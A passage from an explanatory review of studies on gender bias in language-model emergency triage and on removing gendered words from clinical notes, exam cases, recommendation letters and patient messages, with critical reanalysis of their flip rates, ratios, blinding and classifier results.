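| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | +0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

Sampling error is about 0.7 points either way, or 1.3 for Nemotron, so the GPT and Mistral figures are consistent with no bias. Nemotron and Mistral have the same ratio, but Nemotron's net shift against men is more than three times as large as Mistral's and about the same size as Gemini's shift against women.

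Young and Matthews say their ratios show a much larger bias than the percentage Guerra-Adames and colleagues first reported, but a ratio can't be compared directly with a percentage. On the net scale, only DeepSeek clearly exceeds the 2.2 points that Guerra-Adames and colleagues found at the same Boston hospital.

DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where the woman was scored as less urgent in 91 flips and the man in 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. A delay could be most dangerous for these patients, though the comparison can't show which score was right.

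Young and Matthews checked the scores against the hospital's admission rates at each level. Among patients DeepSeek placed at the same level, admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, within the 3-point limit the researchers had set in advance. They present this as an example of two measures of fairness giving conflicting results.

The admission check may be too coarse to detect the bias. Suppose levels 2 and 3 each contain 40% of the women, and the bias moves 4.4% of all women from level 2 to level 3. These women would make up about a tenth of the women at level 3. The hospital admitted DeepSeek's level 2 patients about 15 percentage points more often than its level 3 patients, so the move would raise the women's admission rate at level 3 by only about 1.5 points. The check could easily miss a bias as large as DeepSeek's.

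### What blinding did

Kappa again measures agreement with the nurses' scores.

| Model | Flip rate, plain | Flip rate, blinded | Ratio, blinded | Kappa, plain | Kappa, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.22 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.99 | 0.458 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 1.00 | 0.535 | 0.446 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.93 | 0.496 | 0.456 |
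| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.99 | 0.436 | 0.208 |

According to the appendix, the blinding also removed references to age outside the patient line and changed leftover pronouns to "they" or "their". The swap had changed only the name, the gender word and the pronouns, so Keisha's and DeShawn's records should be identical after blinding. A word such as "husband" in the complaint would remain in both versions.

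A clumsy replacement rule could leave small differences between the paired texts, for example if it turned "him" into "they" but "her" into "their". This can affect only records that contain such pronouns, and the fields are mostly short phrases and numbers. Gemini also scored the same blinded pairs differently in only one case in 200. That rate would probably have been higher if the texts had differed in any important way.

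The ratios also suggest that the texts were identical. A model given the same text twice cannot favour the version that was originally the woman's, so its ratio should be close to 1. The ratio is close to 1 for every model except Gemini, whose 1.22 is based on only about 50 flips and has a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.20. DeepSeek's fall from 2.15 to 1.00 therefore follows from the design, which would have brought any model's ratio close to 1, however biased the model was before.

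The blinded flip rates are best read as noise floors. Nemotron's 63.5% is close to the 67% expected from choosing at random among three levels. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee stable answers, because online services process many users' requests together in batches. Bellibatlu and colleagues explain that tiny rounding differences can depend on which requests share a batch. They measured a floor of only 2.3% for one online model at temperature zero, so rounding alone may not account for Nemotron's instability.

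Young and Matthews measured random variation directly only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%. They still conclude that all five models respond to gender more than chance would explain, partly because every plain flip rate exceeded the 5% they allowed for random variation. Three models also exceeded 5% on blinded pairs. The plain flip rates for Mistral and DeepSeek are almost the same as their blinded rates, so flip rates alone show no response to gender in either model.

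The direction of DeepSeek's flips still shows a clear bias against women. This bias is the strongest in the study, but an auditor who compared only DeepSeek's 12.0% with its 11.9% would have missed it.

The blinded rates are only approximate floors for the plain prompt, because deleting the patient's details can make a model less stable. That probably happened to Nemotron, whose agreement with nurses fell by more than half. DeepSeek has a second estimate, which is also close to 12%. When Young and Matthews replaced a patient's name with another of the same gender and race, 9.9% of DeepSeek's scores changed.

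In their later audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews measured how often rerunning the same prompt changed the answer for all 24 model configurations they tested. Changing the patient's race or sex altered answers more often, but by a median of only half a percentage point. Women's pain was not consistently rated higher or lower than men's. These findings don't refute DeepSeek's triage result, because pain assessment is a different task and most of the models were different.

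### Whether age carries the remaining bias

Young and Matthews also tested the two models that had favoured men on the version that kept age and removed only name and gender, and on two partial swaps.

| Edit to the original record | Gemini: flip rate, ratio | DeepSeek: flip rate, ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Name and gender swapped | 11.7%, 1.34 | 12.0%, 2.15 |
| Gender swapped, name kept | 19.2%, 1.00 | 11.0%, 1.57 |
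| New name of the same gender and race | 18.5%, 0.82 | 9.9%, 1.02 |
| Name and gender removed, age kept | 18.0%, 0.95 | 12.9%, 1.25 |

With name and gender removed, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25, and it fell to 1.00 when age was also removed. Young and Matthews conclude that age, alone or in combination with the clinical details, accounts for DeepSeek's remaining bias.

This can't be right for a swapped pair, because Keisha and DeShawn are both 59. With name and gender removed, age doesn't distinguish the woman's record from the man's. If Young and Matthews had blinded both versions and kept age in both, the two texts would again have been identical, and the ratio should have been about 1.

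Young and Matthews got the 1.25 by comparing the score of each pair's only age-preserving record with the score of the original record, which still had a name and a gender. They got the 1.00 by comparing the scores of two blinded records. They don't explain what the ratio means when one of the two records has no gender. If it counts how often women's and men's original scores were less urgent than their blinded scores, then 1.25 describes bias in the scores of the original records.

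This comparison also depends on the numbers of women and men, because each patient appears only as recorded, whereas a swapped pair always contains one woman and one man. The group from which Young and Matthews drew their sample was 53.8% female. With that mix, an unbiased model could produce a female-to-male ratio of about 1.17 simply because there were more women.

Age could still change how strongly a model responds to a stated gender. With the plain prompt, Gemini's ratio rose from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those 65 and over, while DeepSeek's peaked at 2.90 among middle-aged patients. Removing age from both versions but keeping name and gender would test this. If DeepSeek's ratio then fell well below 2.15, age would be contributing to the bias.

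Wong (2026) used a different test and found the opposite age pattern in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*. Wong gave three models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the patient's stated age and gender, and ran each version 30 times. The table shows how often the models sent the patient to an emergency room.

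| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man or woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The likely reason is idiopathic intracranial hypertension (raised pressure around the brain with no known cause), which mainly affects women of childbearing age. Claude mentioned it for every 25-year-old of either gender, but for men it almost always listed a possible tumour or other mass as well. Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent investigation whichever diagnosis is right, because the condition can cause permanent blindness. But no clinician checked the recommendations, and Claude did recommend urgent evaluation in many of the "doctor appointment" answers for women.

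When gender was left out for 38-year-old patients, GPT-5.4-mini gave more urgent advice than it gave for either men or women, while Gemini's advice fell between the two. Removing gender guarantees that a man and a woman with otherwise identical records are treated alike, but it doesn't determine whether they get the advice the model would have given the man or the woman. Wong didn't test leaving gender out at age 25, where the gap between men and women was widest.

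### Names and gender words

Swapping the gender word alone changed 19.2% of Gemini's scores, but swapping the name as well changed only 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name makes the patient's gender clearer and the model's answers more consistent. They also conclude that Gemini's bias against women comes from the combination of name and gender, because neither produced it alone.

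A change of service may explain the puzzle better. The original records were scored on one online service, Ollama Cloud, and the three later edited versions on another, OpenRouter. The edits were very different, but 18% to 19% of scores changed after each one, which suggests that most of the changes had a common cause. The noise check can't rule this out, because both of its runs used OpenRouter. But it did produce OpenRouter scores for 500 unedited records, which Young and Matthews could compare with the Ollama Cloud scores for the same records.

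DeepSeek's runs all used the same service, so its results are easier to trust. Swapping the gender word alone produced a net shift of about 2.4 points against women, just over half of the 4.4 points for the full swap. Names could therefore also have a substantial effect, although Young and Matthews attribute DeepSeek's bias to the gender word alone.

The partial swap also creates contradictory patients, such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male", whose female name may weaken the effect of the word "male". The name-only edit doesn't show the effect of a gendered name, because it replaced one woman's name with another's. To measure that effect by itself, Young and Matthews would have to leave out the gender word and compare Keisha with DeShawn.

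Tests of names need several names per group, because an unusual result for one name can look like a group difference. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Google's small Gemma 3 model seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but nearly all of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The model rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's on a ten-point scale, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. EQUITRIAGE's pools of 20 names make this error much less likely.

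### The cost of removing the patient line

Young and Matthews had decided that an intervention should lower kappa by no more than 0.05. Blinding met this standard for Gemini, Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano, but it lowered kappa by 0.089 for DeepSeek and 0.228 for Nemotron.

The missing age could account for much of this loss, since the same vital signs can mean different things at 25 and at 85. Young and Matthews don't report kappa for the version that kept age, so the loss from removing gender alone is unknown. It may be small, because Guerra-Adames and colleagues saw no loss of agreement after retraining their model on gender-neutral Boston records.

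Kappa is also an imperfect measure of how much accuracy the models lost when name and gender were removed. If nurses gave women less urgent scores than they should have, a model that stopped doing so would agree with the nurses less. Even the best model in the study gave the same score as the nurse only 44% of the time, so the models were already poor at the task before those fields were removed.

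### Telling a model to ignore demographics

The third prompt kept name, age and gender in the record but instructed the model to judge only clinical severity and treat identical presentations the same way.

| Model | Flip rate, plain | Flip rate, told to ignore | Net shift, plain | Net shift, told to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | +4.4 | +4.1 |
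| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | +0.5 | −4.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | −1.8 | −1.0 |

The instruction seems to have reduced gender bias in Gemini without lowering its agreement with nurses. It made almost no difference to DeepSeek, which showed the most bias.

GPT-4.1-Nano showed no clear bias under the plain prompt, but with the instruction its net shift against men was about as large as DeepSeek's against women. Young and Matthews report the rise in its flip rate as greater sensitivity to gender, and the direction of its flips supports that interpretation. Mistral's flip rate also nearly tripled, but its flips were split almost equally between the two directions, so the instruction may only have made its scores less stable. Scoring identical records twice under this prompt would show how much of either increase was noise.

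Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered all five models' agreement with nurses. DeepSeek's net shift against women roughly doubled, to 8.6 points, because its flip rate rose to 57.5%, even though its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35.

The step-by-step results may be unreliable. Gemini gave 93% of patients a score of 1, the level for people who need resuscitation. Young and Matthews think that listing risk factors led the models to rate every patient as an emergency. Their software may instead have misread the answers. The prompt set out numbered steps and asked for the score at the end, and replies could not exceed 1,024 tokens. If a reply was cut off before the score, software looking for a number might have picked up the "1" from the first step. Reading a sample of the replies would show whether this happened.

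### Proxies in triage records

Removing names and gender from a record can leave other clues to the patient's gender, and comparing two versions blinded in this way can't detect the effect of those clues. Young and Matthews cite Zhang (2026), *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, as evidence that bias can persist through them. Zhang's study doesn't test this, because every record in it stated the patient's gender, race and age.

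Zhang took 220 emergency records from the same Boston hospital and added a sentence to the start of each. The sentences covered 32 facts that supposedly should not affect triage, such as insurance, housing, neighbourhood crime and time of arrival. Each fact had a favourable and an unfavourable version, for example private insurance or no insurance. GPT-4o mini scored every record with each version and with no added sentence.

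For about three-quarters of the facts, the favourable and unfavourable versions led to significantly different average scores. In some cases both versions moved the score in the same direction. Zhang takes this as a sign that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. The model could also be reacting to the addition of any sentence at all. Yang and colleagues propose a suitable control, adding the same irrelevant sentence to every record and measuring how far the answers move.

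Some of the sentences are also medically relevant. A patient who has just left hospital, who fears a violent partner or who put off treatment because of the cost may well need more urgent attention, so a changed score in these cases isn't necessarily bias.

The results compare groups only by race, and none concern gender. At the same level of urgency, White patients were more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, so it could rate White patients as more urgent without using their race. Zhang doesn't measure whether this made the model's scores differ by race.

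The same method could work for gender. The list includes fear of a partner and night shifts in manual labour, which probably both differ in frequency between men and women. A researcher would have to measure that difference in real records and then check whether each fact changes the score. The sentences would also need editing, because the favourable one about transport includes the phrase "recognizing his symptoms promptly", which puts a masculine pronoun into every record, including those that describe the patient as female.

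## Removing gendered words from the text that models learn from

Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained a model on gender-neutral records and measured the effect on triage scores. Most other experiments that edit training text measure only whether a model can still infer gender, or which pronoun it chooses. Deleting a few hundred gendered words from hospital notes made patients' gender much harder to infer and barely affected how well a model recognised most diseases. Deleting only a short list of obviously gendered words did not hide patients' gender, because with more training a model could infer it from the rest of the note.

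### Ranking the words

Minot and colleagues wanted to build a list of gendered words from the notes rather than from a dictionary. They used MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, with more than two million documents on 46,520 patients. They removed numbers and dates, since a high body weight, for example, can make it more likely that the patient is a man. Then they split the notes by the patient's sex and ranked the words in each group from most to least common.

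To compare the two rankings, they used a measure called rank-turbulence divergence. A word with rank *f* in the women's notes and rank *m* in the men's notes contributes:

contribution = ((α + 1)/α) × |1/*f*^α − 1/*m*^α|^(1/(α + 1))

The divergence is the sum of every word's contribution. A word with the same rank in both groups adds nothing. The setting α controls how much rare words count, and Minot and colleagues chose 1/3, which turns the formula into 4 × |1/∛*f* − 1/∛*m*|^(3/4). At this value, a difference between ranks 1 and 2 counts 5.6 times as much as one between ranks 1,000 and 2,000.

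*Allotaxonometry and rank-turbulence divergence* (Dodds, Minot and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure as a way to compare any two ranked lists, from tree species to baby names. Dodds and colleagues prefer ranks to frequencies partly because a sample gives poor estimates of how often rare words occur. Ranks also make it easier to handle words that occur in only one group, which tie for last place in the other group's list. Tied words each get the average of the places they occupy, so a rank can end in .5. The method is still in use. *A suite of allotaxonometric tools for the comparison of complex systems* (St-Onge, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) describes software for it in three programming languages.

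For "wife", the published ranks are 5,545 in the women's notes and 245.5 in the men's. Their cube roots are 17.7 and 6.26, and the reciprocals of those are 0.056 and 0.160. The difference between the reciprocals is 0.103. Raising it to the power 3/4 gives 0.182, and multiplying that by 4 gives 0.73. The table repeats this calculation for six more words and treats the seven as if they were the whole vocabulary.

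| Word | Rank, women's notes | Rank, men's notes | Contribution | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wife | 5,545 | 245.5 | 0.73 | 30% |
| husband | 495 | 5,114 | 0.53 | 52% |
| prostate | 9,436 | 1,576.5 | 0.35 | 66% |
| breast | 1,075 | 4,673.5 | 0.34 | 80% |
| hypothyroidism | 1,239.5 | 2,920 | 0.24 | 90% |
| osteoporosis | 2,354 | 7,003 | 0.24 | 99.9% |
| cervical | 1,554 | 1,551.5 | 0.002 | 100% |

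"Cervical" comes last because it can refer to the cervix or to the neck, and Minot and colleagues think the two meanings balance out. A weakness of counting single words is that "cervical" gets the same low score in "cervical cancer", which reveals a patient's sex, as in "cervical spine", which doesn't.

A list drawn from the notes still has an advantage over general knowledge of language. Minot and colleagues also ranked words by how strongly BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, associates them with words such as "she" and "he". "Grandmother" came 4th in that ranking but only about 3,500th in the notes, where it is a weak sign of the patient's own gender. Flomax, a drug often prescribed for prostate problems, came 10,891st for BERT and 11th in the notes, so someone who relied on BERT's associations would delete "grandmother" and keep Flomax.

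### Deleting words up to a limit

The researchers set a limit on the share of the divergence to remove, then deleted words from the top of the list until the next word would exceed that limit. In the seven-word example, a limit of 70% removes "wife", "husband" and "prostate" but keeps "breast", which would take the total to 80%. In the real notes, 268 words accounted for the first 10% of the divergence. Each further 10% required removing more words than the last, because words further down the list contribute less. Most notes kept roughly their original length up to a limit of 30%, but many became drastically shorter at higher limits.

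The method does not distinguish explicit markers from proxies. "Hypothyroidism" and "osteoporosis" are 12th and 13th in the published ranking, and "coronary" is 18th, so even the 10% limit deletes them. Mrs Carter's note would lose both her diagnosis and the mention of her husband.

### Recovering gender from the edited notes

To measure how much gender information was left, Minot and colleagues trained BERT to sort notes into women's and men's. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for sorting no better than chance. If half the notes are women's and the model makes errors equally often for both sexes, a coefficient of 0.94 means it sorts 97% of the notes correctly.

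They first deleted 20 hand-picked gendered words from a smaller collection of about 1,300 hospital documents. The table shows the coefficients for BERT and for Clinical BERT, a version with extra training on hospital notes.

| Words deleted | Passes through the training notes | BERT | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 20 chosen by hand | 1 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 20 chosen by hand | 10 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

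With the words on the short list removed, BERT was almost as accurate after ten training passes as it had been with every pronoun in place. After one pass, the list had appeared to remove gender completely, but only because one pass through a small collection was not enough for BERT to learn the clues that remained. The collection follows patients over time, so BERT may also have learned to recognise individuals if notes on the same person were in both the training and test sets. When a classifier fails on neutralised notes, the notes may be free of gender clues, or the classifier may need more training.

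The ranked list worked better. On MIMIC-III, removing its first 268 words lowered the coefficient from above 0.9 to about 0.2, which is equivalent to 60% correct answers in an evenly split sample. The coefficient then changed little until the researchers had removed nearly 80% of the divergence, when it fell to about zero.

The 0.2 is best treated as a minimum, because longer training might have raised it, as it did with the hand-picked list. These models also process at most 512 tokens of a note, so they could not use any clue that came later. Current language models can process the whole note and contain far more medical knowledge than BERT.

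### The cost to disease recognition

Minot and colleagues trained other classifiers to detect the ten most common conditions in the same notes. Before any deletion, the coefficients ranged from 0.23 for urinary tract infection to 0.67 for coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries). For six of the ten conditions, the coefficient did not drop notably until they had removed about 80% of the divergence. At the highest limit, the coefficients for most conditions had fallen by between 5% and 40% of their original values.

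The exception was urinary tract infection, whose classifier lost all its predictive power. Women made up 61% of the patients with this diagnosis, and the researchers suggest that anatomical differences in how the infection presents may explain the loss. But the classifier had barely worked before the gendered words were removed, so the drop was small.

A simpler, word-counting program covered 123 conditions. With half the divergence removed, it detected most of them about as well as before. The losses had little to do with the share of women among the patients, so there was no sign that deleting words mainly harmed the detection of either women's or men's diseases.

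These results make it plausible that a model can do without most gendered words for most diagnoses. But the classifiers were not very accurate and may not have used the finer details that deletion removes. A program can still detect heart disease without the word "coronary" if the note mentions a stent or a bypass. A doctor reading the same note, or a stronger model answering a harder question, might need the missing word. The test also didn't measure gender bias in the diagnoses, because it included no gender-swapped pairs.

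### Neutral pronouns for doctors and nurses

Medical text also contains gendered words for people who aren't patients. Older papers often refer to any surgeon as "he", and a model trained on them may do the same. *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Schaefer and Roberts, 2025) neutralised such pronouns in 379,000 abstracts of medical papers from 1965 to 1980 and trained a model on the edited text.

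Their software has to work out whom each pronoun describes, which a word list can't do:

1. It finds every gendered pronoun in an abstract.
2. Llama-3.1-405B, a large language model from Meta, names the person the pronoun refers to.
3. The same model labels that person as a patient or trial participant, an occupation, a named individual, an author of the abstract, an animal or something else.
4. If the label is "occupation", the software replaces the pronoun with a form of "they" and corrects the grammar where necessary.

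In a sentence about a surgeon, "most of his time" therefore becomes "most of their time". "Dr. Mora and his staff" stays unchanged because Mora is named. Schaefer and Roberts left patients' pronouns alone, since a patient's sex can be medically relevant. The patient label takes priority, so a surgeon who is having an operation keeps "his" or "her". The double forms in the Nantes records, by contrast, applied to the patient's own job.

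The labelling was accurate. In a check of 250 pronouns, Llama found 94 of the 97 that referred to occupations. It wrongly labelled only one other pronoun as referring to an occupation, so at most one patient's pronoun would have changed by mistake.

Only 1,400 of the 379,000 abstracts, about 0.4%, contained pronouns that needed changing. Schaefer and Roberts then trained one copy of BERT, 1965BERT, on the original abstracts and another, MOBERT, on the edited set. To test the models, they took 50 sentences from later abstracts, ten for each of five occupations, and hid a pronoun in each sentence. The models had to fill the gap with a form of "he", "she" or "they".

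| Model | Medical training text | Chose a form of "they" |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | None | 40% |
| PubMedBERT | Medical abstracts, unedited | 20% |
| 1965BERT | Abstracts from 1965 to 1980, unedited | 4% |
| MOBERT | The same abstracts, 1,400 of them edited | 70% |

The gap between 4% and 70% is too large to be chance, even with 50 sentences, and the two models differed only in the edits. Editing such a small share of the text had a surprisingly large effect, probably because 1965BERT learned most of what it knew about gendered pronouns for occupations from the edited abstracts, which were the ones where the software had found such pronouns.

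BERT-Base already chose "they" in 40% of the sentences before it was trained on any of these abstracts. Training on unedited text from the 1960s and 1970s therefore created much of the problem that the edits solved. Training on the edited text gives a gain of 66 points over the model trained on unedited text, but 30 points over BERT-Base.

MOBERT used "they" in every sentence about a physician or surgeon, but in 70% of sentences about a doctor, 60% for a practitioner and 30% for a nurse. (These figures average 72%, slightly more than the reported total.) Schaefer and Roberts attribute the differences to how often each word occurred in the edited abstracts. That is consistent with the result for "physician", which occurred 298 times, but it can't explain why "practitioner", with 68 occurrences, scored twice as high as "nurse", with 64. BERT's earlier training may have linked "nurse" to "she"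 so strongly that the edits didn't undo it. With ten sentences per occupation, the difference could also be due to chance.

A model that answered "they" to everything would score 100% on this test. None of the five groups of sentences was about patients, so it is unknown whether MOBERT still writes "she" for a woman with ovarian cancer. Schaefer and Roberts also did not test decisions about patients, and they leave trials in diagnostic software to future work. Their method may stop a model from assuming that surgeons are men, but that is no reason to expect the model to treat male and female patients more equally.

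### Clues left in medical exam cases

BERT is now a very old model, so newer evidence is needed on what remains after neutralisation. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) provides some. It audits de-identification, the removal of personal details before someone shares a text, using 1,249 patient descriptions from medical exam questions. The edits were to text that a model reads, not text it learns from, but the problem of leftover clues is the same.

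Standard de-identification software had already replaced words such as "woman" with placeholders but left many pronouns and kinship words. Duong and colleagues wrote a program that uses word lists and a grammatical analysis of each sentence to find these words, then either blacks them out or substitutes neutral ones, such as "they" for "he". It edits a word unless the analysis links it to someone other than the patient or to no person. In 41% of the edits, the analysis could not identify whom the word described, often because the name was missing. Leaving those words in would have revealed noticeably more about patients' gender.

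GPT-4o mini then read each version and estimated whether the patient was male or female. The researchers measured its success by AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher chance of being male to a randomly chosen man than to a randomly chosen woman. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

| Version of the case | AUC |
|---|---|
| De-identified, with remaining gendered words | 0.89 |
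| Those words blacked out | 0.74 |
| Those words neutralised | 0.72 |

Neutral wording hid gender about as well as blacking out the gendered words, and it kept the sentences readable for people and models. Neither method brought the score close to 0.5. A simple word-counting classifier trained on the neutralised cases reached only 0.62, so GPT-4o mini was probably using medical knowledge that a program can't learn from about 1,500 examples.

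In 874 of 1,513 tests, GPT-4o mini's estimate after neutralisation was still closer to the patient's true sex than its guess without any text. Only 4% of these tests contained a gendered word that the program had missed. A sex-specific medical term, such as one for pregnancy or menstruation, appeared in 32% of them, compared with 13% of the tests where the text had hardly changed the estimate. Duong and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining information about sex comes from clinical content, which no list of gendered words can cover.

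That is probably right for many cases, but two-thirds of the 874 contained none of the listed medical terms. Some of these may include weaker proxies, such as a disease more common in one sex. In others the model may have defaulted to "male", which counts as a successful inference whenever the patient is a man. The AUC doesn't have this problem, because a lean towards "male" for everyone doesn't change the order of the patients.

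If a hospital plans to give a model neutral records, it matters whether the model defaults to "male". For some patients, the model's estimate was further from their true sex with the text than without any text. Neutralisation raised the share of these patients from 18% to 30% among women and from 10% to 17% among men. Duong and colleagues attribute the difference between women and men to the model falling back on "male" when the gendered cue is gone. The pattern reversed when the baseline was the model's estimates for cases in which the gendered words were simply missing. Compared with those estimates, neutralisation misled the model about 33% of the men and 19% of the women. This would make sense if deleting the words makes a model lean towards "male" more than replacing them does.

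The audit also covered people's occupations, but those results are hard to use because the de-identification software had mostly put its occupation placeholders where the text mentioned the clinician or no job at all. Neutralisation lowered the measure of how much the text revealed about occupation by only 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1.

As in the study by Tsintsiper and colleagues, GPT-4o mini mostly did not guess when it was allowed to answer "unknown". In a sample of open-ended questions about sex and occupation with that option, it gave no value for 74% of questions on the unneutralised cases and 92% on the neutralised ones.

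Neutralising the cases made little difference to GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the exam, which was 73.0% both before and after neutralisation and 74.1% with the original text. Accuracy was only 42.8% without the patient description, so the model did need the case to do well. The average may hide a loss of accuracy in cases where sex matters. In the 35 cases where swapping the sex of the people in the original had often changed the model's answer, accuracy was 45% before neutralisation and 40% after. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance.

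In languages with grammatical gender, such as French, Duong and colleagues expect that the program would have to black out more words.

### When a wrong guess still reveals gender

BERT's score of −0.06 after one training pass was misleading because the model had not yet learned the clues to gender. A model can also fail to guess gender because the text points to the wrong one. To demonstrate this, Duong and colleagues replaced the gendered words their program had blacked out with their opposites, such as "she" for "he" or "husband" for "wife".

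GPT-4o mini now guessed most patients' sex wrong, so anyone who reversed its answers would be right most of the time. Its AUC was 0.18, further from chance (0.5) than the 0.74 for blacked-out words, because it ranked most women as more likely to be male than most men. Measures that count only right answers still rated this version as the best in the study at hiding patients' sex. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 25% to 77%.

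A fixed swap is an extreme case, and nobody would publish records edited this way, but the result shows that tests of neutralised notes can't rely on low accuracy alone. Accuracy well below chance means the notes still contain gender information.

### Recommendation letters without gendered words

Exam cases and hospital notes describe bodies, so some clues to gender unavoidably remain after gendered words are removed. Letters of recommendation should contain fewer of these clues. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,992 letters about doctors applying for anaesthesiology training at a US hospital programme. Of these letters, 69% are about men.

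The researchers replaced names with placeholders and changed every masculine pronoun, title and kinship word to its feminine counterpart, so that all the letters appeared to be about women. They considered using "they" instead but feared it would disrupt the grammar. Then they trained three models to tell which letters had originally been about men.

With only the names removed, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, identified gender correctly 99.9% of the time. With the gendered words changed as well, it was right 63% of the time. That is below the 69% a model would get by answering "male" for every letter, though Alexander and colleagues call it well above chance.

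The results for each gender are better evidence that some information about gender remained. DistilBERT correctly identified 40% of the letters about women and wrongly classified 26% of those about men as being about women. These two figures would be about the same if the letters had contained no clues it could use. Its average accuracy across the two genders was 57%, compared with 50% by chance. With about 900 test letters, that is a small but real effect, equivalent to a Matthews coefficient of about 0.14. BERT scored far higher, at 0.88, on hospital notes after 20 words were removed.

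Alexander and colleagues next used two methods to look for the remaining clues to gender. SHAP estimates how much each word changes a model's answer, and TF-IDF finds words distinctive of one group's letters without using the model. Words such as "delightful", "humanitarian" and "children" pointed to women, and "military", "combat" and "humble" to men. For each method, the researchers masked the ten strongest nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender and retrained the models.

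| Letters | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit markers changed | 57% | 55% | 56% |
| SHAP words also masked | 56% | 57% | 50% |
| TF-IDF words also masked | 57% | 54% | 50% |

The table gives the average of the accuracy for women and the accuracy for men. For DistilBERT and RoBERTa, the changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. Masking up to 60 words evidently had little effect, which suggests that the remaining information is spread thinly over many words.

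Llama 2's score on the main measure fell 15 points to exactly 50%, most likely because the model had stopped telling the letters apart. Its overall accuracy rose to 69%, the share of men in the collection, and its other scores are also what a model would get by answering "male" every time. The researchers report the drop as the largest reduction in gender clues, but the other two models, trained on letters with the same kinds of words masked, still found some.

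The researchers had no data on who was accepted, so they couldn't test whether the leftover clues affected any applicant. They also doubt that every clue should be removed. "Humanitarian" and "military" may describe real experience, and masking them to hide an applicant's gender would also hide that experience.

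## Patient messages and case descriptions rewritten without gender

Unlike exam cases, which professionals write, many of the texts that clinical models handle come from patients. The health record software supplier Epic already uses GPT-4 to help staff answer patients' messages. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) removed gender from such messages and found that models changed their advice more often than when given the original again. Adding typos changed the advice about as often, so the result is weak evidence that the missing gender mattered.

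### Nine edits to the same messages

The messages came from two collections. OncQA contains records of invented cancer patients, written by GPT-4, each with a question from the patient. The other collection consists of posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms and ask doctors for advice. After the researchers left out conditions specific to one sex, 61 cancer cases and 147 posts remained. (Elsewhere the paper gives the total as 225.)

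A small model, Llama-3-8B, made the gender edits. For removal, its one-sentence instruction was to take out the gender markers and change nothing else. In the printed example, a "51-year-old female" with melanoma becomes a "51-year-old individual", and "She is" becomes "They are". Llama-3-8B also rewrote messages in an uncertain tone ("I think", "maybe") or a colourful one ("Oh god", "really"). A simple program made the other five kinds of edit, such as adding typos or extra spaces.

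GPT-4, two Llama models and the medical model Palmyra-Med then answered every version three times at temperature 0.7. Llama-3-8B read the answers and recorded whether each one advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or similar resource. Gourabathina and colleagues counted how often this advice changed after an edit and subtracted how often it changed when a model answered the original again. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

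| Edit | Manage at home | See a clinician | Have a test or other resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Removing gender changed advice about managing at home only 0.4 points more often than typos did, and each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. Removing gender affected advice about tests more than typos did, but exclamation marks affected it nearly as much. Colourful language changed the advice most on all three questions.

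Even these small differences may not be due to gender, because the language model that made the gender edits may also have reworded other parts of the message. To check, the researchers could have asked Llama-3-8B to rewrite each message without changing gender, much as Yang and colleagues paraphrased one sentence in their exam questions.

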